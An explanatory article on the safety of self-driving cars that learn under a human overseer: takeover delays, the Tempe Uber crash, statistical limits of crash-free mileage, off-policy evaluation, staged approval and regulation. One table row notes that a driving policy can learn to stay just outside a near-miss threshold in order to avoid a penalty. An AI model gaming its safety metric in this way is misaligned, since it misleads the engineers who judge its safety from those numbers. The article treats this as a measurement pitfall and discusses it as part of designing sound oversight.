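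In this example, missed interventions account for ten times as much of the risk as the person's own driving errors. Halving $\varepsilon$ would lower the total only from 0.11 to 0.105, while halving $\kappa$ would lower it to 0.06. Keeping the overseer alert therefore reduces risk more than hiring a better driver.

The proof does not account for the overseer's alertness. It assumes that the decision to intervene depends only on the state and the proposed action, so the overseer responds instantly and as well in the third hour as in the first minute. HACO's own cost function, however, allows for late interventions.

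### The strongest evidence for human oversight

Supervised learners have had few violations in practice, despite the limits of the proofs. In Li and colleagues' tests, HACO had about 30 in its whole training run, or about 1 per 1,000 steps, while a learner using proximal policy optimisation had about 24 per 1,000 steps (about 24,000 in a million). H-DSAC's safety cost per step was about a twelfth of an unsupervised learner's.

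Even per-step comparisons may understate how much the overseer helps. The unsupervised averages cover a million steps, including a long period in which the policy already drives fairly well, while HACO's average covers only the first 30,000 steps, when a learner is at its worst. Comparing the same early period would be fairer and would probably show a wider gap. EGPO's results support this, since the car with an overseer completed training drives about as often as an expert from the beginning.

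These results come from favourable conditions. Li and colleagues' overseers kept their hands on the wheel, worked in sessions of about an hour, and rested for at least three hours afterwards. They also drove on 27% of the steps, and staying alert is much easier when the car needs help every few seconds than once a day.

Less suitable overseers did worse. PVP's training safety cost was 0.7 per 1,000 steps in the H-DSAC experiment but 3.2 in the one by Xue and colleagues, where the overseers were inexperienced students who had to cope with random delays. Some of this gap arises because the second experiment had shorter training and also counted leaving the road as a safety cost. Although their sessions lasted no more than 30 minutes, the students rated the concentration PVP required at 4.5 out of 5.

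### How long a takeover takes

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 21 m during a 1.5-second delay before braking. Real delays are often longer. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from a warning or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 test conditions, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds.

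Drivers who were supposed to be monitoring the road took 2.14 seconds on average to respond, compared with 2.80 seconds for those whose car let them do something else. An overseer is also supposed to monitor the road, but may not always do so. The table shows how other conditions changed the average in within-study comparisons. The distances are for a car at 50 km/h.

| Condition | Change in takeover time | Change in distance |
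|---|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +18 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | +17 m |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | +7 m |
| Being able to anticipate the takeover request | −0.54 s | −8 m |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | −8 m |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | −14 m |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal | −1.41 s | −20 m |

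The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car.

An overseer's task is also harder in that a learning car may give no sign that it is about to make a mistake, whereas most participants in these studies responded to an alarm. The overseer first has to realise that the car isn't going to brake, and the studies mostly don't measure the time that takes.

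Averages also hide the slowest responses. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times could be much longer than the averages and that collisions come from the outliers. They add that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. For illustration, suppose one overseer's delays average 2.25 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long upper tail typical of reaction times. One takeover in 20 would then take longer than about 4.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 57 m in that time.

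### When the system improves and attention falls

A better policy gives the overseer less to do, which can make the overseer worse at the job. Suppose an early policy makes 60 dangerous mistakes an hour and a busy overseer misses 1% of them. That causes 0.6 collisions an hour. After some training, the policy makes only 10 such mistakes an hour, but the overseer has started to relax and misses 20%. There are now 2 collisions an hour, although the policy makes a sixth as many mistakes. If the overseer keeps missing 20%, collisions fall below the original 0.6 an hour only when the policy makes fewer than 3 dangerous mistakes an hour.

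These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect will differ between people. But they show why the middle of training may be more dangerous than the beginning.

### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented case of an overseer losing attention is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system was on its second lap of an established test route at night, with one operator on board. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 72 km/h when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

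The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then it could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, leaving such braking to the operator.

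The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car, travelling at 63 km/h, hit and killed the pedestrian.

The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car was roughly 105 m away when the system first detected the pedestrian. With the average urgent delay of 2.25 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 72 km/h stops in about 79 m, which is consistent with this judgement. The extra 1.33 seconds for a handheld device increases the stopping distance to about 106 m, roughly the whole distance available.

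The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for the conditions that made this failure likely and so dangerous:

- Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests, without fully replacing them.
- It had removed the second operator from its test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that this happened less than five months before the crash, and that Cruise used two.
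- It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the recordings.
- It had not adequately recognised that people stop paying attention to automation that usually works, and had no effective measures against it.

The board also listed the pedestrian's unsafe crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. It ruled out operator fatigue, inexperience and lack of knowledge of the system.

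This crash shows how completely an overseer can lose attention, though one case is not enough to estimate how often that happens. The operator had looked away for long periods throughout the trip, so nothing unusual preceded the fatal lapse. The car was also following a planned route, using a system its developers knew well. A car that tries unfamiliar actions to learn would need closer supervision.

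Crash counts from supervised robotaxis measure the car and its overseer together, so they can't show how safe either is alone. Suppose a fleet with safety monitors has 2 crashes and 100 interventions. If one intervention in ten prevented a crash, the cars alone would have had 12 crashes, but if only one in 100 did, they would have had 3. To find out how many crashes were prevented, engineers would have to replay each intervention in simulation and estimate what the car would have done without it. Oversight is harder for remote staff because a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m during every half-second of delay in the video link.

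### When the overseer's expectations go stale

An overseer can learn the habits of a finished system, but a vehicle's habits change while it is still learning. HACO updates its policy at least every 100 steps, or about every ten seconds of driving. By the end of a 50-minute session, the person has supervised about 300 versions of the policy, most only slightly different from the last.

Suppose an overseer has seen the car start to brake 45 m before a queue many times, always from 50 km/h. After an update, the car no longer brakes at that point. The overseer waits for it to brake until it is 40 m away, then takes 2.25 seconds to respond, during which the car travels 31 m. Even with braking at 6 m/s², the car hits the queue at about 34 km/h. Someone who had never seen the car brake correctly might have intervened earlier.

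Experience with a takeover situation normally helps. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded one second faster the second time they faced one. But after an update to the driving policy, that experience can give overseers a false sense of security. The change may also be hard to notice, because a policy can improve on average while getting worse at one manoeuvre.

A sensible precaution is to update the policy only between driving sessions. Before each session, engineers can run the old and new versions through the same simulated scenes and show the overseer where they differ most. The first drives with a new version should be slow and cover those situations. The car learns more slowly this way than it would with updates every few seconds, and the precaution helps only with changes that appear in the simulator.

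### Making missed errors less likely, and less harmful

Lower speed is the simplest protection because it shortens both the distance covered during the delay and the distance needed to brake. The table is based on braking at 6 m/s². The last row adds the effect of a handheld device to the average urgent delay.

| Delay before braking | Stopping distance at 30 km/h | Stopping distance at 50 km/h |
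|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (automatic brake) | 8 m | 20 m |
| 1.5 s | 18 m | 37 m |
| 2.25 s | 25 m | 47 m |
| 3.6 s | 36 m | 66 m |

At 30 km/h, even the overseer with a phone can stop the car in less distance than an overseer at 50 km/h who responds in 1.5 seconds. But a policy that has practised only at 30 km/h has not learned to drive at 50 km/h, so engineers eventually have to raise the speed, which raises the risk.

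A second person in the car can catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions independently, both miss only 1%. But if half of each person's misses happen when both have stopped paying attention, both miss at least 5%. A second person who can only shout a warning also loses time. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and taken away a layer of protection. Uber brought the second operator back after the crash. The NTSB's conclusion is an expert judgement from one investigation, and it does not show how many crashes a second person prevents.

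Limits on working time have weaker support. Li and colleagues and Xue and colleagues kept sessions short and required three hours of rest, but they didn't compare session lengths. Short shifts should reduce tiredness, but they would not have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened 19 minutes into automated driving and did not involve fatigue.

Attention monitoring addresses that case more directly, if it works while the car is moving. A camera that sounds an alarm after two seconds of looking away would have gone off about 4 seconds before the Tempe impact. An operator reacting with an average urgent delay would then have had barely enough room to stop. More importantly, the alarm would have gone off many times earlier in the trip, and Uber could have ended the test. The company later introduced live monitoring of its operators and brought back the second operator, changes the NTSB described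 as a start on fixing its poor oversight. But a camera can only check where somebody is looking, so it won't detect an overseer who watches the road and trusts the car too much.

The car can also announce a manoeuvre two or three seconds in advance, for example by saying "merging left", so that the overseer can veto it before it starts. The evidence for this is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when they could anticipate the request, and that sound worked much better than a visual signal alone. People will probably stop listening if the car announces every small correction, so it should announce only manoeuvres that are new or that the anomaly predictor rates as risky. Announcements also don't reveal what the car has failed to understand. Before the crash in Tempe, the car was planning a right turn at the next junction, so it would have announced the turn and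 not the pedestrian.

An automatic brake that works independently of the learning policy is the most valuable addition, because it does not depend on sustained human attention and responds much faster than a person. If the Tempe car had begun to brake at 6 m/s² within 0.3 seconds of detecting the imminent collision, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 45 km/h instead of 63 km/h. The impact would have had only about half the energy, though it might still have killed her. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk of testing. According to Fortune, Uber also told the board that its new software would have detected the pedestrian and started to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact, though this was the company's own assessment.

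The brake should use its own sensors where possible, because one that relies on the policy's perception will miss any pedestrian the policy misses. Engineers also have to decide how early the brake acts. If it acts as soon as the gap is shorter than the normal stopping distance, it will prevent more collisions but also block every merge into dense traffic. If it waits until a collision is almost certain, the learner can practise merging, but the brake will often only soften the impact, so the overseer will again have to prevent the collision.

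## Deciding whether the evidence allows the next stage

Somebody has to decide when the car may drive faster, use busier roads or attempt manoeuvres that its emergency brake used to block. Most of the records come from earlier versions of the policy, and the road data measure the combined performance of the car and its overseer. Whoever decides needs to know how much of this evidence still applies and how much risk it rules out.

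### What to measure

| Measure | What it should show | How it can mislead | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training violations per km | The harm done while learning | A car that waits on the ramp has none, and easy kilometres dilute the rate | Count violations and successes per attempted manoeuvre |
| Near misses | Danger that has not yet caused a crash | A policy that loses reward for a time to collision below 1.5 s can learn to stay at 1.6 s | Add a second definition that plays no part in training |
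| Takeover rate | How often the policy needs help | It also falls on an easier route or with a less attentive overseer | Compare like roads, and review stretches without a takeover |
| Missed alarms | Dangers that the anomaly predictor overlooked | Engineers can count only the dangers that somebody noticed | Stage known dangers on a closed course |
| False alarms | Needless interruptions | Once the car has obeyed an alarm, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise | Replay a sample in simulation without the correction |
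| Simulated results with oversight off | What the policy itself has learned | The simulator may be wrong about tyres, sensors or people | Repeat some of the tests on a closed course |

The takeover rate is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose the overseer takes over twice per km in town and once every 5 km on a ring road. If the car drives 50 km on each in the first month, there are 110 takeovers, or 1.1 per km. If it drives 10 km in town and 90 km on the ring road in the second month, there are 38, or 0.38 per km. The rate has fallen by about two thirds although the policy has not changed. Separate rates for the two types of road would have shown no change.

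A less attentive overseer is harder to detect, because the log does not record missed takeovers. A second person can look for them in the recordings. Suppose the overseer takes over 30 times in ten hours, and the reviewer finds 10 more moments that needed a takeover. A month later, in another ten hours, the overseer takes over 15 times and the reviewer finds 15 more. Takeovers have halved, but the number of situations that needed one has fallen only from 40 to 30. The overseer now misses half of them instead of a quarter, so the car is in more danger.

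The count also depends on what qualifies as a takeover. Under California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, as it stood in January 2025, companies had to record a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. A company could therefore leave out a takeover it considered cautious. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since changed its reporting rules, which now focus on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck in traffic, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A car can record hard braking without anyone's judgement, but braking hard is sometimes the right response, and a policy that brakes too gently would score better on this measure.

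### The rule of three

A record without collisions is only as strong as the amount of driving behind it. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the rate of an event is about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without one. The rule also works for hours and kilometres, so 30 hours without a near miss give an upper limit of about one per 10 hours. The limit rises to about $4.7/n$ if one event occurs and $6.3/n$ if two do.

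Li and colleagues' campus run lasted 100,000 steps, or about 2.8 hours. Even if the car hit nothing, the run would rule out only rates above about 1.1 collisions per hour. A car that averages one collision per hour has a 6% chance of driving for 2.8 hours without one. The same limit sounds much better when expressed as 3 collisions per 100,000 steps.

The hours also have to include the situations that matter. If the car merged 40 times in those 2.8 hours without a collision, the data rule out only a collision rate above about 7% per merge, no matter how well the car followed its lane the rest of the time.

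The rule fails if engineers keep driving until they get a long enough stretch without a near miss. Suppose they require 30 consecutive hours without one, to rule out a rate of one in 10 hours. A car with that rate has only a 5% chance of passing in its first 30 hours. But if the clock restarts after every near miss, the car will eventually pass, after about 190 hours on average. By then it will have had about 19 near misses, all before the final 30 hours. Engineers should therefore fix the length of the test in advance and count every near miss in it.

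### What mileage can and cannot show

Fatal crashes are so rare that the same arithmetic leads to enormous distances. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a calculation by the research organisation RAND, which used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, it would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.09}\times 100\text{ million}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

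without a death. A fleet of 100 cars that averaged 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years. The distance depends on the rate chosen for comparison. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, for example, it would be 250 million miles.

Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death, because its chance of passing is only 22%. The chance is 5% for a car as safe as the average driver and 74% for one ten times as safe. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

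*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries to show that a car is safe. Some of the comparisons in the report would take hundreds of billions of miles. The problem is worse for a car that is still learning, because its policy would change long before the test was over.

Legal minimums are far smaller. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a driver on board before it can apply to test without one. If the car has no crash in that distance, we can rule out only crash rates above one per 16,700 miles. American drivers average about 515,000 miles per police-reported crash. A car that crashed ten times as often as that would have a 38% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. Testing over this distance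 can expose a very bad system, but it isn't enough to establish that a system drives as safely as a person.

Near misses provide evidence faster than collisions because they are more common. If one near miss in 100 becomes a collision, 30 hours without a near miss would suggest a collision rate below one in 1,000 hours. Showing this by counting only collisions would take 3,000 hours. However, the ratio is an assumption, probably based on ordinary driving. If one near miss in ten becomes a collision when the car tries an unfamiliar merge, the same 30 hours would suggest only that the collision rate is below one in 100 hours.

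### Why updates weaken the evidence

Every policy update produces a new version with no driving record. Li and colleagues' policy kept learning throughout its 2.8 hours on the campus, so the final version had driven for almost none of that time. To collect evidence about a particular version, engineers have to stop training and test it unchanged.

They can limit how much an update matters by limiting how much it changes. Suppose that in every state the old policy visits, the new policy's choice differs from the old one's with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In a drive of $T$ steps, the chance of any difference is then at most $T\varepsilon$. Until the first difference, both policies do the same thing, so

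$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{collision})\le P_{\text{old}}(\text{collision})+T\varepsilon .$$

For a one-minute drive of 600 steps, a limit of one in a million per step adds at most 0.0006 to the collision probability. A limit of one in 1,000 still looks small, but it can add as much as 0.6, so the old record provides almost no guarantee. The bound is pessimistic because most differences are harmless. To tighten it, engineers need to know which differences are harmful.

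If the car will keep learning on the road, an approver may also have to judge the learning process itself. Each trial is then a complete training run rather than a single step. If ten independent runs all stay within their limits, the chance that the next run exceeds them could still be as high as 26%. After a single successful run, such as the one on the campus, that chance could be as high as 95%. Simulated runs are easy to repeat, but their results apply to real roads only to the extent that the simulator matches real driving.

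### Carrying evidence over to a new version

*Simulation replay* runs the old and new policies through the same recorded scenes. If they choose nearly the same action for 99% of 300 recorded hours, engineers can concentrate on the other 3 hours. If the differences are mostly in merges, the old policy's record provides little evidence of how the new one merges, so further testing should start there. As with any replayed log, the results become less reliable once the new policy acts differently from the recording.

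In *shadow running*, the new policy receives live sensor data and proposes actions, but the old policy or a person drives. This reveals missed objects, sudden jumps in proposed steering and differences from the driver's actions, at little extra risk. It can't show what would happen if the car took the proposed actions. If the new policy proposes entering a 2 m gap and the car stays on the ramp, nobody finds out whether the other driver would have yielded. As with recorded driving, the new policy also never has to recover from its own mistakes.

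A *staged release* limits the damage if these checks miss something. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes a collision every 10 hours of driving. If 20 cars each drive for eight hours on the first day, there will be about 16 collisions unless somebody intervenes. If only one car gets the update and engineers withdraw it at the first collision, there will be at most one. But the first car should perform the manoeuvres that the update changed, because engineers would learn very little from a day on an empty road.

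### Estimating a new policy's risk from old drives

*Off-policy evaluation* uses drives by an old policy $\pi_0$ to estimate how a new policy $\pi$ would perform. The basic method counts a recorded drive more heavily if the new policy is more likely to have produced it. The weight of drive $i$ is

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and the estimated rate of near misses is

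$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_iC_i,$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the drive included a near miss and 0 if not.

Suppose the old policy took the first available gap in 100 of 1,000 merges, with 4 near misses, and waited for a later gap in the other 900, with 2 near misses. The new policy would take the first gap half the time, so each early merge has a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$ and each late merge has a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. The new policy's estimated near-miss rate is $(4\times5+2\times0.56)/1000$, or 2.1%, compared with 0.6% for the old policy. Engineers therefore know, before any car uses the new policy, that it would probably more than triple the rate of near misses.

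The estimate needs a confidence bound before anyone relies on it. If no weight can exceed $w_{\max}$, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

$$\hat J+w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

In the example, the guaranteed bound is about 21%, which is too loose to be useful. A common approximation based on the normal distribution gives 3.8%, but it is unreliable with only six near misses. With 100,000 recorded merges and the same proportions, the guaranteed bound would fall to about 4%.

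The method deteriorates quickly as the policies diverge. A measure of how much information remains is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With one decision per drive, the 1,000 merges provide about as much evidence as 360 drives by the new policy. If each drive contained five independent decisions of this kind, 1,000 drives would provide only as much evidence as about 6. With ten decisions, a handful of drives would dominate the estimate, making it nearly meaningless. Weighting cannot supply evidence about actions that the new policy might take but the old policy never took.

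Supervised driving adds another difficulty, because some of the recorded actions are the overseer's and nobody knows how likely the overseer was to choose them. Engineers could cut each drive off at the first takeover, but that would remove the outcomes of the very drives in which something went wrong. Other methods of off-policy evaluation rely less on weights by using a learned value function or a model of traffic. Their estimates vary less, but are biased if the value function or traffic model is wrong about actions that the old policy rarely took.

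### A staged plan

The plan below takes a policy from the simulator to a public road. Its numbers are illustrative, and each test uses a fixed version of the policy. The actual numbers should be set before the tests begin by an approver, ideally one outside the team that wants to proceed to the next stage.

| Stage | Test | Move up | Hold and investigate | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, oversight off | 3,000 varied drives | The car causes no collision and completes at least 90% of its manoeuvres | It causes 1 to 3 collisions or completes too few manoeuvres | 4 or more collisions: return to the last version that passed |
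| Closed course | 300 encounters with dummies and test cars, plus 60 planted errors | No contact, and the overseer catches every planted error | One contact or one missed error | Two or more in total: return to the simulator |
| Public road at up to 30 km/h, with an overseer and an independent brake | 300 hours | No collision and at most 6 situations that needed a takeover | 7 to 15 such situations | More than 15, or any collision that the car caused: return to the closed course |

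A planted error is a mistake that engineers program the car to make, such as failing to brake for a foam dummy, without telling the overseer when it will happen. On the public road, a second reviewer counts the situations that needed a takeover, including those the overseer missed. Collisions that the car did not cause also block the move to the next stage until engineers have checked whether the car's behaviour contributed.

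By the rule of three, a clean result in the simulator puts an upper bound of 0.1% per drive on the collision rate, provided that the simulator is accurate. A clean result on the closed course puts upper bounds of 1% per encounter on the contact rate and 5% on the overseer's miss rate. The 300 hours on the road rule out collision rates above one in 100 hours, but that bound is far too loose to be sufficient by itself.

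Combining the results gives a better limit on missed takeovers. Six necessary takeovers in 300 hours put the 95% upper limit on their rate at about one every 25 hours. If the overseer misses at most 5% of them, it misses at most about one every 500 hours. Because the calculation uses two separate limits, the overall confidence is only about 90%. It also assumes that the overseer is as alert on the road as on the closed course, where everyone expects something to go wrong. The independent brake and the low speed should reduce the harm from any misses.

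This evidence could justify a small next step, such as raising the limit to 40 km/h with the same protections, but not removing the overseer. At an average of 25 km/h, American drivers go about 33,000 hours between police-reported crashes.

A car that learns continuously would never complete the third test, because no version of its policy would last 300 hours. Learning and testing therefore have to alternate. The car learns for a limited time under the conditions of its present stage, then engineers freeze the policy and repeat the simulator and closed-course tests. If the new version passes, one car uses it on the road first, and the 300 hours start again. At six hours of driving a day, 300 hours would take one car 50 days or ten cars five days. The car should also repeat the relevant tests if it will drive in snow, has a new sensor or has a different group of overseers, even if the policy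 is the same.

### What the law requires

#### United States

The main US federal rule on crashes is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It requires companies to report crashes but not to ask permission before a test. NHTSA issued the order in April 2025, and it took effect that June and applies for three years from its issue. It covers prototypes, with or without a safety operator. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, sets off an airbag or leads to a tow-away. They have until the middle of the following month to report certain crashes that caused only property damage.

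The order applies if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company has to report a crash even if the overseer took the wheel two seconds before impact. But only the companies NHTSA has named in the order have to report, so a university team that isn't named has no duty to report under it.

NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), kept these requirements unchanged and rejected proposals to add near misses and total mileage. Without mileage, an approver can't calculate a crash rate from the reports. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of possible defects, not a basis for like-for-like comparisons. It acknowledges that automated driving and driver assistance were sometimes confused in earlier reports. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

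A software update that corrects a safety defect comes under separate recall procedures. The order has no special category for a system that learns while driving. Its report form has a field for the version of the automated system, so the developer of a learning car needs to save and number each version the car drives with.

#### California

California requires a permit before any test on a public road. The company must first test the car under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable, and determine that driving on those roads is reasonably safe. A trained test driver must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over immediately. The training has to match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology.

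Since the April 2026 revision, the application must also include a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must cover the safety of the AI as well as hardware, cybersecurity and operations. The company identifies each car's software version when it applies. Once it has a permit for driverless tests, it needs further approval for seven listed kinds of change. For a light vehicle, this approval requires at least 25,000 miles of testing with a driver. The California DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, location, speed and the weather it drives in.

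The California DMV's definitions and its conditions for a permit to test with a driver do not distinguish a car that learns on the road from one with fixed software. The definitions describe testing as driving to assess, demonstrate and validate what the system can do. Driving to teach the system is arguably a different purpose, and the DMV bars autonomous driving on public roads except as its regulations permit. A developer should therefore ask the DMV whether a testing permit covers this driving before starting, and explain in the safety case how updates will stay within tested limits.

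#### The UN regulation

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation sets uniform requirements for approving vehicles and is numbered 185 in the amended text, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks such rules. Manufacturers need a safety case and a company-wide system for managing safety.

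The forum also considered a parallel technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises its main requirements as a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The summary mentions no separate procedure for a car that learns while driving. Monitoring after release could reveal that an update has made a car worse, but only once the car is on the road. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

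#### Great Britain

To be authorised in Great Britain under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than the average driver in the RAND calculation, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding.

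The Act's standard concerns what a vehicle can do, which is hard to establish for a policy that may change by the next day. None of the provisions described above sets specific conditions for learning on the road. A developer can comply with them most easily by updating the policy only between drives and recording which version drove where and which tests it had passed.
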